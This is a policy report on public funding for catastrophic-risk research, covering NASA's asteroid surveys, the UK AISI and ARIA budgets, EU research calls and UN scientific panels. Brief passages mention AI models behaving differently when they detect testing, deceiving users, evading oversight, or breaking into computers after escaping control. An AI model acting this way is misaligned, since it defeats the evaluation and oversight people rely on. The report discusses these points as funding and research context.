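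Local politics also helped DART. Congress began funding it in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it in a budget. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland was finishing a solar probe and had no other planetary mission to work on. In September 2022 DART hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Nearly all of DART's funding came before the impact, so the mission's success can't explain it. In the fiscal year that began days after the impact, the next mission, NEO Surveyor, still received only $90 million, about half of the $174.2 million that NASA had projected it would need.

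### NEO Surveyor's delays

An asteroid 140 metres wide can be dark and hard to see in ordinary light. NEO Surveyor will detect the heat that asteroids give off after the Sun warms them, and it will be able to look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* reports that the astronomer Amy Mainzer told Congress that NASA missed the 2020 deadline because it lacked sensitive enough telescopes. The auditors blame inadequate funding, which is consistent with her explanation because a more sensitive telescope was the main thing NASA needed to buy.

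NEO Surveyor's design comes from a proposal that repeatedly lost to solar system exploration missions in competitions for funding. According to *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*, the project advanced because of a 2019 National Academies study and strong support from Jim Bridenstine, then head of NASA.

Even then, NEO Surveyor was delayed because NASA, not Congress, held money back. NASA didn't provide what the project requested for 2021. Congress approved $142 million for 2022, but NASA did not let the project spend most of it, according to *ASD Funding for NEO Surveyor*, a lobbying paper from the Alliance for Space Development.

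Delays made the telescope more expensive. In May 2021 NASA expected it to cost between $896 million and $991 million and to be ready to launch in the first half of 2026. By November 2022, when NASA committed to building it, the estimate had risen to $1.6 billion and the deadline had slipped to June 2028. The auditors attribute much of this to unstable funding. Renegotiating contracts after one delay added $136 million. In March 2025 the project still had too little in reserve to cover all its known risks.

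The official launch deadline is still June 2028, but the spacecraft could launch as early as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review's *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025). In October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest part, was ready.

The NEO Surveyor telescope has fared well in recent budget requests. The president's 2026 request would have cut planetary science by almost a third from its 2024 level but slightly increased funding for planetary defence. The 2027 request would cut planetary science by 26 per cent but still fund NEO Surveyor. This may have little to do with fear of asteroids. The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* notes that two other missions close to launch also kept their funding, and the 2026 request proposed cancelling a mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within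 about 32,000 kilometres of Earth in 2029.

The 2027 request also leaves out the amounts from earlier years. *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (House Science Committee, 2026) said in April that comparisons below the level of NASA's main accounts were "unknown", so even the committee that oversees NASA couldn't say how funding for planetary defence had changed.

In May, House appropriators proposed $283.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope to keep its launch on schedule (Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). That is $22 million less than NASA had planned a year earlier. The Senate's draft would give NASA $24.9 billion in all, about $6 billion more than the president requested (Smith (2026), in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). Four senators, three of them with local interests, signed a letter asking for $320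 million for the telescope (Kelly, Padilla and colleagues (2026)). Two represent California, where NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory manages the project, and one represents Arizona, where NASA pays for one of the main ground surveys.

### How much of the risk is gone?

For large asteroids, nearly all of it. Ord's figure of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century starts from the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits Earth in an average century, which is about 1 in 6,000. None of the 95 per cent that astronomers have found is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years, so the remaining risk comes from the other 5 per cent:

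1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

That is a twentyfold fall. For asteroids wider than 10 kilometres, like the one that probably killed the dinosaurs, Ord puts the chance at less than 1 in 150 million, because astronomers are confident they have found almost all of them. Comets from the outer solar system are a separate danger and can arrive with little warning.

At $3 million to $5 million a year, the first 12 years of the search cost around $50 million. The estimated risk fell because the asteroids that astronomers found turned out to be harmless, not because the search changed any asteroid's path. If one had been on course for Earth, the estimate would have risen sharply, and the search would have given people time to respond.

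The second survey is less than half finished. NASA had found 24 per cent of objects of 140 metres or more by September 2014, 40 per cent by January 2019 and 45 per cent by April 2025. Progress seems to have slowed, but NASA estimates the total from a sample of the sky, so revising that estimate can change the percentage without any new discoveries. The Alliance for Space Development quotes a NASA estimate that finishing would take at least 30 more years. NEO Surveyor is required to find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous objects within five years of starting work, and is meant to reach 90 per cent within 12. If it launches in 2028, NASA could meet the 2020 goal in about 2040.

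An object of 140 metres could devastate a region, but it wouldn't endanger humanity. NEO Surveyor should also find some of the large asteroids still undiscovered, but most of the money since 2012 has gone towards preventing regional disasters. Governments dealt with most of the extinction risk from asteroids while the budget was still tiny.

### Would the same conditions work for other risks?

Four features that seem to explain the asteroid search's success are neither sufficient nor necessary for a large budget. The search has a countable target, one agency is responsible for it, astronomers can estimate the remaining risk, and no industry loses money when they find an asteroid. All four features were in place by 2005, yet for years afterwards NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. American biodefence receives billions of dollars a year without having all four.

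Because progress towards the target could be counted, failure was easy to prove. The National Research Council, Dreier and the inspector general could each say how far behind NASA was, and in 2022 Congress required a report every year until NASA reaches 90 per cent. The auditors use the 140-metre goal as a model of a good target and contrast it with a goal to "increase NASA contributions to international cooperation", which has no number or date.

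A separate budget line helped more than making one agency responsible, because the NEO Surveyor telescope no longer had to compete for money with missions to other planets. NASA, the responsible agency, had itself kept the telescope short of money. The 2023 national strategy also divides the work among 17 federal bodies, and in May 2025 the coordination office had only one full-time civil servant.

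| Condition | Pandemics | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A countable target | Yes, for vaccines and other products | Yes, for research on its effects | Partly, for tests of models |
| One responsible agency | No | No | CAISI for testing, but not for research in general |
| A measurable remaining risk | Roughly, for natural pandemics | No | No |
| No strong interests opposed | Mostly | No | Mostly, for research alone |

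Pandemic research comes closest to the asteroid search in having a goal whose progress anyone could count. A health agency could promise a tested prototype vaccine for each of the roughly two dozen virus families that infect people. But nobody could work out the remaining risk by subtraction, as astronomers do with large asteroids near Earth, because viruses evolve and people can make new ones, whereas those asteroids stay much the same from one century to the next.

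The risk of nuclear war depends on the decisions of a few leaders, so counting warheads doesn't show how likely a war is. Research on the effects of a war is easier to plan than research on its likelihood. Congress could fund runs of the National Academies' four scenarios on five climate models, and maps of the flammable material in 20 cities, all due by a fixed date. This would cost little, as Spaceguard did. The obstacle is that the weapons laboratories have a stake in the results.

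AI differs most from asteroids in how well its risk can be measured. Even if CAISI set a goal of testing every leading model before release and met it, the danger could still be growing, because a new model may have abilities that no existing test covers. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Opposition to research funding is less of a problem. Companies were among those who asked Congress this year to give CAISI more money, though they might be less supportive if the findings led to limits on their products.

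CAISI's proposed increase rests partly on commercial aims, much as the asteroid search grew because it was also expected to find destinations for astronauts. Adding a more popular purpose worked for asteroids because both purposes needed much the same thing, a better catalogue of objects and their orbits. The work needed for safety and for commercial advantage overlaps less. A test that compares American and Chinese models on office work may help sell the American ones, but it provides very little evidence about whether people could lose control of either.

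## How does a commitment become money in the United Kingdom?

A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can count on Parliament to approve its spending, so a promise that the Treasury has agreed to fund nearly always becomes money. AISI began as an announcement in April 2023 and now has a planned budget of £60 million a year, about seven times CAISI's. It is harder to tell how much of the money in any announcement is new. The £240 million that ministers pledged to AISI in 2025 amounted to a cut in its yearly budget, and in October 2026 they announced another £120 million without saying which years it would cover.

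### From announcement to outturn

Ministers can announce money at any time, but the main decisions come in a Spending Review, when the Treasury negotiates with each department and sets its spending limits for several years. The review of June 2025 fixed day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and investment budgets until March 2030. The Treasury counts research as investment, so research bodies' budgets were set for the longer period. Another review is due in 2027, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), and that review could change budgets for the later years.

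Each department then divides its limit among the bodies it funds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has £58.5 billion for research over the four years from April 2026 (DSIT, 2025). It plans to give £38.6 billion of this to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which funds most university research grants, and £240 million, or about 0.4 per cent of the total, to AISI.

Parliament still has to approve the money every year by voting on documents called Supply Estimates. Members of Parliament (MPs) can reduce or reject an Estimate but not increase it, and the Commons last rejected one in 1919. Because the votes cover broad areas of a department's work, an MP who wants more research on loss of control cannot specify "no less than £80 million for AISI", as American legislators can for an agency in a committee statement. The MP instead has to persuade a minister, who has to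 persuade the Treasury.

The main vote comes in the summer, after the financial year has begun in April, and an earlier vote funds departments until then. Changes during the year go through Supplementary Estimates, usually in February or March. If any of the money announced in October 2026 is for the current year, MPs will probably vote on it then.

The body that receives the money can spend it on its own staff and computers, or invite outside researchers to apply for grants. AISI does both. It is a directorate of DSIT rather than an independent agency, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, so civil servants run its research under a minister.

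Actual spending can still differ from the plan. If a department overspends its limit, auditors qualify its accounts and the Commons has to approve the excess. Underspending causes much less trouble, so cautious managers tend to leave a margin. DSIT now gives itself more freedom to carry money into another year, move it to a different programme or withdraw it from work that is going badly, such as a call for proposals that attracts few applicants. It says its published plans are a guide and may not match actual spending.

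That is sensible management, but it makes it harder to check whether a promise was kept. Suppose AISI spends £54 million of its £60 million. DSIT could give AISI the other £6 million the next year, or spend it on satellites. Both are within the rules, and an outsider with only the original plan could not tell which had happened.

### AISI's budget since 2023

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its original purpose was partly commercial. Besides making the technology safe, ministers wanted Britain to develop its own abilities in it and public services to adopt it. Within months the taskforce was concentrating on tests for dangerous abilities, and in November 2023 it became the AI Safety Institute. The government said it would keep funding at the taskforce's 2024/25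 level every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

The £100 million was start-up money, not an annual budget, so it can't be compared directly with the later figures. In the 2025 Spending Review the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pledged £240 million for AISI, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. Civil Service World listed the sum as part of £2 billion for a government plan to develop and use AI more widely.

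DSIT's plans, published four months later, split the £240 million into £60 million for AISI in each of the next four years. AISI had £66 million for 2025/26, so the pledge cut its annual budget by 9 per cent, even though the total was more than three times that budget. DSIT says in a footnote that the money is meant to "maintain current operations".

Inflation further reduces the value of the flat £60 million. The table shows what it would be worth in 2025/26 prices if prices rose by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, or by 3 per cent.

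| Financial year | Planned budget, £ million | Value at 2% inflation | Value at 3% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 66 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 2026/27 | 60 | 58.8 | 58.3 |
| 2027/28 | 60 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| 2028/29 | 60 | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| 2029/30 | 60 | 55.4 | 53.3 |

By the last year AISI would be able to buy 16 to 19 per cent less than in 2025/26. To keep up with prices over the four years, it would have needed about £277 million at 2 per cent inflation, or £284 million at 3 per cent, instead of £240 million. The fall in what it can buy may be larger than these figures suggest, because AISI competes with AI companies for researchers, whose pay can rise much faster than general prices.

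DSIT had money for other research. In the same plans, the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky projects, rises from £184 million to £400 million a year, and DSIT says it will look for chances to give ARIA more. Ministers chose to expand ARIA and hold AISI's budget steady, even though AISI was their main contribution to international work on AI safety after the Bletchley Declaration.

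### What the extra £120 million could mean

A year later the government changed its mind. On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing AI systems, research and technical standards. The announcement gave no years for the money. The table shows how much difference the years make if the new money comes on top of the flat £60 million.

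| Years covered by the £120 million | Extra per year | AISI's budget in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027/28 only | £120 million | £180 million |
| 2027/28 and 2028/29 | £60 million | £120 million |
| 2027/28 to 2029/30 | £40 million | £100 million |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £30 million | £90 million |

The £120 million is perhaps most likely to cover three years, because the existing plan ends in March 2030. AISI would then have £100 million a year. With inflation at 2 per cent, its budget in the final year would be worth about 40 per cent more than in 2025/26. This is a substantial increase, though much smaller than one might expect from comparing £120 million with a yearly budget of £60 million. Nearly a third of the new money would only make up for the earlier cut and inflation.

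A one-year funding increase would be much less useful. AISI could spend it on computing time or a large round of grants, but it couldn't responsibly hire permanent staff whose salaries it couldn't pay the following year.

AISI may also have moved to another department. The press release setting out the government's new plans on AI risk on 12 October came from the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but not from DSIT. If AISI now belongs to the culture department, anyone checking the increase will have to trace the money from DSIT's accounts to the culture department's, and check that the old £60 million moved too.

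### What was in the October 2026 package?

The £120 million was part of a larger package, which Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put at around £600 million. The sums Reuters listed add up to £621 million, of which about £415 million is for security. The other £206 million includes £60 million to invest in British companies, £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, £30 million for regional mayors and £18 million for a chip design academy.

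Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), published in the London newspaper City AM, reported that the total had passed £700 million by Budget day. The new items included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will look for and respond to AI agents operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. Ministers had announced most of the £700 million four days earlier, so adding the two headline figures to get £1.3 billion would count most of the money twice.

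The security items differ a lot in how well they fit the idea of research on a global catastrophe.

| Item | Sum | What it pays for | Research on catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Using AI to detect and track biological threats | Largely, apart from routine surveillance |
| Rest of the biosecurity initiative | £65 million | Surveillance, and medical countermeasures for priority pathogens | Partly |
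| AISI | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | Largely |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences | No |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | No |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Monitoring rogue AI agents and responding to incidents | A relevant purpose, but mostly operations |

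A generous count, including the whole biosecurity initiative and all of AISI's money, comes to £285 million, a little under half of the £621 million. A strict count would be lower because it would leave out routine surveillance and testing. The Treasury has not divided the items this way, so any more exact figure would be a guess.

The government's stated reason for the cyber projects is to protect British infrastructure and businesses from attack, which would be worth doing even without any risk of extinction. There is still an argument for including them, because an AI system that escaped its developers' control would probably need to break into other computers, and good defences would make that harder. But much of the work is operational. In two earlier pilots, AI tools helped to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain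 steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Only the £25 million challenge fund inside the Cyber Shield looks much like support for new technology.

The agentic unit is harder to classify. The Cabinet Office defined loss of control as a risk in which "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". It said that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, but named no sum. Sixteen days later, the Budget provided £40 million for a unit to do very similar work, which is unusually quick. Some of that money should count as research if the unit develops new ways to detect rogue agents, but if it only responds to alarms, its work is closer to emergency response.

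### The £200 million in model credits

OpenAI and Anthropic will also supply the biosecurity lab with up to £200 million in model credits, which let its scientists use the companies' AI models for free. If the credits reach that limit, the government's £100 million will be a third of the £300 million total, and the rest will be private.

The credits are a gift in kind, priced by the companies, and don't come from taxpayers or pass through a department's budget. The £200 million is a maximum, so the lab may use much less.

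As with other computing credits, the list price of these credits probably overstates their value to the lab. The gap is smaller if the lab would have bought a lot of access to these two companies' models anyway, which is plausible because its purpose is to apply AI to biology. The gift also creates a possible conflict of interest, because AISI tests models from the same companies.

HM Treasury called the credits "a vote of confidence" in Britain's work on biological threats and rightly presented them separately from the £165 million. The total in Reuters' list also excludes them.

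### How AISI turns a programme into grants

The Alignment Project is an example of what happens after a public body receives its budget. AISI opened the fund in July 2025 with £15 million from public and private backers, including UKRI, ARIA, Canadian public bodies, the American philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, and Anthropic. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million.

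By February 2026 the fund had grown by £12 million to more than £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the increase, so British taxpayers paid for at most a little more than half of it. The British government funds both UKRI and ARIA, and anyone who adds their reported spending to AISI's could count their contributions to the fund twice.

AISI awarded the money to about 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. That is enough to pay a small university team for two or three years, but not to train a large model. AISI accordingly included a good deal of theory in the research agenda it published with the call, and invited people from outside AI, such as economists, cognitive scientists and cryptographers.

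One of its subjects is computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes to solve or to check. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. Researchers want to know whether a person with limited time could likewise check the work of a far more capable AI system, for instance by having two systems argue opposite sides and point out each other's mistakes. A proof that this works under certain conditions would be useful however large the models become. But real systems might not meet those conditions, so theorists need other teams to run experiments.

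Other work in the agenda is more practical. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. AI control researchers assume a model may be trying to deceive its users, and look for ways to get useful work from it without giving it the chance to do harm.

The fund made its awards about seven months after the call, which is reasonably quick for public research money. The backers' pledges had become named projects within a year. It will take longer to find out what the projects spend, because universities have to hire people before they can use the grants.

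### ARIA's programmes on AI and the climate

Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 and gave it unusual independence from ministers, who set its total budget but don't choose its projects. ARIA hires scientists as programme directors for a few years. Each director proposes a subject, gets a budget of tens of millions of pounds and chooses which teams to fund. A subject can therefore receive £50 million even if no minister has promised to work on it.

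The Safeguarded AI programme, worth £59 million, came about in this way. The mathematician and programmer David Dalrymple designed it to find out whether AI systems used in critical tasks could come with mathematical guarantees of safety. In outline, the method has three parts:

1. People, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the part of the world in which the system will act.
2. They state precisely what must not happen, or how small its probability must be.
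3. The AI system proposes an action together with a proof that the action meets this requirement, and a separate, simpler program checks the proof.

For an electricity grid, the model would describe power stations, lines and demand, and the requirement might be that the chance of a blackout stays below one in a million. If the proof failed, the operators would fall back on an older controller.

The first part is the difficult one, because a proof is only as good as the model behind it. Engineers understand power grids well enough to write a useful model, but nobody has a comparable model of how people would react to a persuasive chatbot, or of everything a new molecule might do in the body. The method seems promising for machinery and much less so for general-purpose assistants, the systems people usually worry about losing control of. Even so, the programme is clearly research, and concern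 about very capable AI prompted it.

ARIA's £56.8 million climate cooling programme studies whether people could safely cool the planet or parts of it. In May 2025 ARIA announced 21 projects. Some use computer models or study ethics and international rules, and a few include small outdoor experiments. One team is trying to thicken Arctic sea ice by pumping seawater on to it, and another is spraying fine seawater droplets to see whether they could make clouds reflect more sunlight. A third plans to send tiny samples of mineral dust into the stratosphere by balloon and bring them back to see how they change there.

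ARIA justifies this work partly by citing the danger of climate tipping points, beyond which a change such as the melting of an ice sheet would be very hard to stop. The programme therefore has a fair claim to count as research on catastrophe. Critics object to doing the research because they think the prospect of artificial cooling could weaken efforts to cut emissions, but this objection does not affect whether the programme counts.

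A related ARIA programme has £81 million to develop early warnings of two possible tipping points, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the collapse of a system of ocean currents in the North Atlantic. The three programmes total about £197 million over several years, not far below the £240 million planned for AISI. A search of government announcements for "existential risk" would probably miss most of the three programmes' funding.

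ARIA publishes its programmes and the teams it funds, but Parliament exempted it from the Freedom of Information Act. It therefore has no duty under that Act to tell outsiders why a project received less than its award or how much of a programme's budget went unspent. The exemption probably also helped its directors to choose controversial subjects.

### What happened to the *Future Proof* proposals?

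In 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published *Future Proof*, a report by Ord, Angus Mercer (the think tank's co-founder) and several colleagues. *Future Proof* asked the government to spend more on research into extreme risks, meaning global dangers, including existential ones. It also proposed a chief risk officer for the whole government, computing power for AI safety researchers, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

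The government has done the most on AI. In 2021 it had no institute for AI safety, and it now plans to spend at least £60 million a year on one. It has built large public computers for AI research, and Civil Service World reported that the 2025 Spending Review included money to expand this capacity twentyfold. Safety researchers share these machines with other users, so the expansion only partly meets the proposal.

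Progress on biological risks has been slower. The government published a new biological security strategy in 2023 and guidance on screening DNA orders in 2024, but the guidance was voluntary for companies. The biosecurity initiative of October 2026 is the closest match to the report's research recommendations, and it came more than five years after the report. On risk management, ministers created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office, a smaller job than the proposed chief risk officer.

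The UK has no general budget for research on extreme risks. DSIT's plans list nine organisations and programmes, from the Met Office to the national academies, and AISI is the only one whose main work is on a possible extinction risk. A scientist who wants to study how Britain would feed itself after a nuclear winter has no obvious fund to apply to. UKRI might pay for the project, but the application would compete with proposals from every other part of science.

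*Future Proof* probably deserves little of the credit for AISI. Ministers announced the taskforce nearly two years after the report came out but only five months after the launch of ChatGPT, which had made AI daily news. The report and its authors may still have influenced what the taskforce did, because ministers who suddenly wanted a policy on AI could draw on people who had already thought about the worst outcomes. No similar event has drawn attention to food supplies after a nuclear war, and research on them still has no budget of its own.

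## How do the European Union, the United Nations and joint funds pay for this research?

The European Union funds research on pandemics and some work on AI safety through a seven-year budget that is slow to start and hard to cut. The United Nations pays for almost no research on catastrophes. It has set up a panel of scientists to review the evidence on nuclear war, with about $300,000 over three years, and another to review the evidence on AI, with no budget of its own. Governments also pool money in joint funds such as the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research but has raised much less than it asked for.

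### From a seven-year budget to a grant

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a total EU budget for seven years. All 27 national governments have to agree on it, and the European Parliament can then accept or reject it. The present budget covers 2021 to 2027. Parliament and the governments also pass a law for each large programme that sets out its purposes and its share of the money. Horizon Europe, the research programme, received €95.5 billion, but the EU later moved about €2 billion of this to other uses.

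The Commission then writes a work programme for each field, usually covering two years, and a committee of national officials votes on it. The work programme lists the topics open for applications, with a budget and a deadline for each. A team that wants to model food supplies after a nuclear war can't apply under a topic on antiviral drugs, however good its proposal. Its best chance in Horizon Europe is probably the European Research Council, which takes proposals on any subject and judges them on scientific merit.

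After a call closes, independent experts score each proposal for its scientific quality, its likely effects and its planning. The agency that runs the call funds the highest-scoring proposals until the money runs out. It has five months from the deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant agreements. Once an agreement is signed, the EU must pay the grant, normally part in advance, part after progress reports and the rest at the end.

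### A pandemic call that opens in 2027

The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 4. Health* (2025), adopted on 11 December 2025, lists the current health topics. One is the second phase of a European partnership on pandemic preparedness. It has €33 million, or about 0.03 per cent of Horizon Europe's budget, according to *European Partnership for Pandemic Preparedness (Phase 2)* (2025), a notice from Portugal's innovation agency, ANI. Applications open on 10 February 2027 and close on 13 April.

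Nobody has won this money yet. If the agency takes the full eight months, it will sign the grant in December 2027, two years after the Commission approved the topic.

Even then, laboratories may have to wait for the money. This is a "cofund" action, in which the EU pays part of the cost of a programme that national ministries and research funders run together. Those funders usually hold their own calls for proposals, so a virologist could be applying in 2028.

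The EU pays between 30 and 70 per cent of the cost of such programmes. At 30 per cent, its €33 million would support a programme of €110 million, with €77 million from other funders. At 70 per cent, the programme would cost about €47 million. A national funder may count grants it would have made anyway, so the larger programme is not necessarily better value.

The partnership is meant to pay for research, but it covers epidemics of many sizes, so only part of its money would count as funding for research on global catastrophe under a strict definition. The EU also pays for some work on AI risk through contracts. In 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on the most capable models, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help. One contract was for assessing loss of control, and another was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Some of this work is research,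 but much of it is testing to help the office enforce its rules.

### The proposed budget from 2028

In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for Horizon Europe from 2028 to 2034. That averages €25 billion a year, compared with just under €14 billion in the current period. Part of the increase is inflation, because the Commission stated the sum in the prices of each future year.

Much of the research that teams from several countries do together would be tied to a new European Competitiveness Fund, whose subjects include health and biotechnology, digital technology, and security. Pandemic research fits easily under health, and AI safety could fit under digital technology. Both would have to compete with projects that promise new products and jobs, which would be difficult because their main benefit is preventing disasters.

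The proposal becomes a budget only if the governments agree unanimously and Parliament consents, and governments often lower the Commission's figures. Even the full €175 billion would not guarantee any money for research on catastrophe. Funding for that research will depend largely on which topics officials list in the first work programmes.

### How the United Nations gets its money

The UN's regular budget comes mainly from compulsory dues called assessed contributions. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, approves the budget and divides the cost among the members, largely according to the size of their economies. The United States owes 22 per cent, the maximum for any country, and China owes about 20 per cent. Governments are supposed to pay within 30 days of receiving the bill, but the UN acknowledges that many pay late or only in part.

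The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about 7 per cent less than in 2025, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). In 2026 officials expected to collect only 91.1 per cent of the year's dues. Unpaid dues, including arrears from earlier years, stood at $2.8 billion. The United Nations listed the United States as owing $2.04 billion, China $429 million and Japan $152 million. In *Governments approve major financial reform to alleviate UN cash crisis*, ISHR, a human rights group that follows the UN closely, blames the shortage mostly on non-payment by the United States and late payment by China.

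Until this year, an accounting rule made the shortage worse. Suppose the Assembly approves $100 million, governments pay $90 million, and cautious officials spend $85 million. The UN has $5 million left, but under the old rule it had to credit governments with the full $15 million not spent from the approved budget. This lowered their next bills even though $10 million of it had never arrived. The UN says that under this rule it would have had to return about $1.3 billion in 2027 across its regular and peacekeeping budgets.

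At the end of June 2026 the UN General Assembly agreed that the UN will return unspent money only when it has the cash. This stops the UN from giving back money it never had, but it doesn't make member states pay what they owe. Channel Africa, a South African broadcaster, reported that the change is a four-year trial.

Voluntary contributions are a separate source, with donors choosing whether to give and often what the money is for. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, is funded mostly this way. According to UNIDIR's *Funding and support*, 44 donors, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, gave it $12 million in 2025. UNIDIR puts its funding needs at $16.9 million.

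This kind of funding can also run out. Governments contribute voluntarily to the trust fund of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2025, the IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million. Its cash fell to 14.7 million francs, enough to cover the same annual shortfall for less than five years.

### What the nuclear war panel costs, and who pays

Before the General Assembly votes on a resolution that requires spending, the Secretary-General has to tell members how much it would cost. For the panel on the effects of nuclear war, officials went through the draft resolution clause by clause and estimated the cost of each service it required. The United Nations published the estimate on 12 November 2024, eleven days after governments backed the draft in committee by 144 votes to 3.

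Of the $300,100 total, $158,300 is for the panel's two documents and $92,000 is for videoconferencing. The documents total 55,000 words, so they cost about $2.88 a word, which covers all six official languages. The total also includes $19,000 for the chair's travel but nothing for the travel of the other 20 members. If they meet in person, somebody else has to pay, perhaps their governments or universities.

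UN officials couldn't identify any other work to cancel or delay in 2025 to cover the panel's cost, so they asked for extra money. The General Assembly created the panel on 24 December 2024.

The money comes from assessed contributions, so every member owes a share, including countries that opposed the panel. The United States abstained, but it owes about $66,000 of the $300,100. This is a major advantage of compulsory dues for a subject that nuclear powers would rather leave alone, but the UN can't spend dues that members haven't paid.

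The cash shortage doesn't seem to have stopped the panel's work. Its members were in place by July 2025, according to the Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste welcomes the appointment of Irish professor to United Nations panel* (2025), and first met that September. The panel consulted civil society groups in December, when NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented evidence on economic damage. It held another consultation in New York in April 2026, and UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists a session in Geneva for September. More cuts to UN staff or translation could still delay the final report, since documents take up more than half of the budget.

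So far the panel has produced briefings and consultations, but no findings. Its final report will cover seven fields, from atmospheric science to economics, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The UN's last comparable study came out in 1988. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes calls at the April meeting for more disciplines, younger researchers and regular contact with outside experts. These requests are sensible, but the panel doesn't have the money for any of them.

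Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the atomic bombing of Nagasaki and is one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters after the first meeting that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Nation, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). His remark was unfortunate because the panel had not yet reviewed the evidence. Researchers still disagree about whether nuclear war would cause human extinction, and the nuclear powers that voted against the panel will look for signs that it had already decided.

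### Who pays for the scientific panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the AI panel in August 2025. Its 40 members review existing research, and the Assembly gave them no power or money to commission new studies. In the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources". It also invited governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute, and asked for those contributions to be made public.

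In practice, "existing resources" meant staff borrowed from elsewhere in the UN. The UN's technology office coordinates the secretariat, three people from the United Nations University helped edit the first report, and nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN system. Their salaries are part of the panel's cost but appear in other budgets, some of which are shrinking.

The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain supplied the rest, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology industry (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel only reviews other people's work, but its secretariat wrote that without these donors the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities".

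In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the report for not stating how much each donor gave or on what conditions, and for not separating cash from help in kind. They don't accuse the panel of bias, but they want it to publish these details and each member's interests. They also want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money is linked to a particular piece of work.

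Their concern became more pressing in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Four of the panel's 40 members also have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These ties make it unwise for the panel to keep the size of the donations it receives private, even though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

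Pooling would help protect the panel from individual donors, but it wouldn't guarantee enough money. The climate panel already has a common trust fund, but its income no longer covers its costs. Assessed contributions would solve both problems if governments paid them. A budget of $1 million a year would add about 0.03 per cent to the UN's regular budget.

The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said at a United Nations briefing that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. Unlike the climate panel's summaries, which governments negotiate line by line, the report doesn't need government approval.

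The panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems are lacking. The panel's work brings loss of control to every government's attention but includes no new experiments on it. The next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. Governments will review the panel's future during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027, so permanent support is not guaranteed.

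### What the Pact for the Future has paid for

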